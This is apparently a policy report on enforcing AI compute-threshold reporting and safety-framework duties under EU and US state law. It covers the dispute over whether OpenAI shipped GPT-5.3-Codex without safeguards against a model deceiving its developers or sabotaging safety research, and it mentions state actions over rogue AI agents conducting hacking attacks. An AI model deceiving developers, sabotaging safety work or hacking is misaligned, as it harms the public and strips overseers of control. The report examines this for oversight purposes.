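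The risk of reputational damage probably deters false reporting most among well-known companies that sell to cautious customers. A small, little-known developer has less to lose, and so does one that plans to release a single model and close.

Fines on the company may also matter little to the manager who decides what to report. In financial reporting, US law addresses this problem by requiring chief executives of listed companies to certify the accounts personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. The EU's notice of a threshold crossing requires no such certification. Adding it would put pressure on the few people who prepare the estimate, who are the most likely to know if it is wrong.

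The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI and asked the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable under the state's existing law on deceptive trade practices. The case is about harm that the state attributes to ChatGPT, not about reporting. Florida has also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). If the court granted it, OpenAI would face an outside check that the Florida legislature hasn't required.

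### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

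OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first model to get that rating. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

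California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to have been no official finding since, so the allegation remains unproven.

The dispute shows how published documents can help with enforcement. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its release because both were public, and its accusation reached the business press within days. It couldn't have done the same for training compute, which OpenAI doesn't have to publish. Compute estimates can raise similar arguments about wording, because a developer can rely on an unclear term such as "failed experiment".

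Good faith would only partly protect a company in such a case. In Illinois, the good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but not the separate violation of failing to follow its framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's own reading might excuse a statement that it had complied, but the company might still be liable for missing safeguards.

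In a different matter, California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards.

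California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit claims public nuisance and violations of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on a compute threshold, so the state can pursue both without proving how many operations OpenAI used.

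This is probably how American states will handle serious incidents, regardless of their reporting laws. It makes the $1 million cap less important after a disaster, but it doesn't help officials find undeclared training runs beforehand.

### Whether liability can replace measurement

Defenders of documentation duties can argue that a regulator doesn't need to measure anything to encourage truthful reporting. A developer that writes down a compute figure can't know what evidence will turn up later. An engineer may leave, a supplier may fall out with the company, or a court may order the company to hand over its messages. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine and can extend that to ten. A company may therefore find it safer to tell the truth, and its staff may refuse to put their names to a figure they know is false.

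Legal protection for whistleblowers makes this more plausible. Illinois protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report violations to the state. California goes further by letting those employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as Wilson Sonsini notes. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to DLA Piper.

The argument works only if the company has made a statement that somebody can prove false. The table shows whether the argument holds for three ways of misreporting to the Commission in the invented case.

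| What the developer does | Is there a false statement? | Who could contradict it? | Does liability deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records 26 days for a 58-day run | Yes, once the AI Office has the documents | The cloud company, with a bill for 58 days | Yes, if someone is likely to compare the two |
| Relabels half its synthetic data to get below the threshold | Perhaps, though the figure may be defensible | A few employees | Hardly |
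| Keeps no record of the run and notifies nobody | No, until an official asks about it | The cloud company, if anyone asks it | Only through the fine for failing to notify |

Liability therefore works best against the crudest lies, and only if the company expects someone to check its report against other evidence. It lets a regulator measure less, but some measurement is still needed. Occasional checks of cloud bills could be enough to worry a company that had recorded the wrong number of days, because it wouldn't know which bills officials would request.

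The law could make it harder for a company to hide a large run by staying silent. At present a company below the threshold makes no statement to the Commission unless the AI Office asks for one. The EU could require an annual declaration from every company that uses enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP, stating the size of its largest training run even if it was below the threshold. At 60% utilisation and the H100's 8-bit speed, the duty would start at about 2.3 million chip-hours a year, which cost roughly $4 million to rent. A company that hid a run would then have to lie in writing, and the EU could require an executive to sign the declaration. People in many countries have to file a tax return even when they owe nothing, for much the same reason.

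For the relabelled data, the declaration would also have to state when the company classified each batch, so an auditor could compare the dates with the company's logs. If the dates matched and the Commission's rules allowed the label, there would be no false statement to punish.
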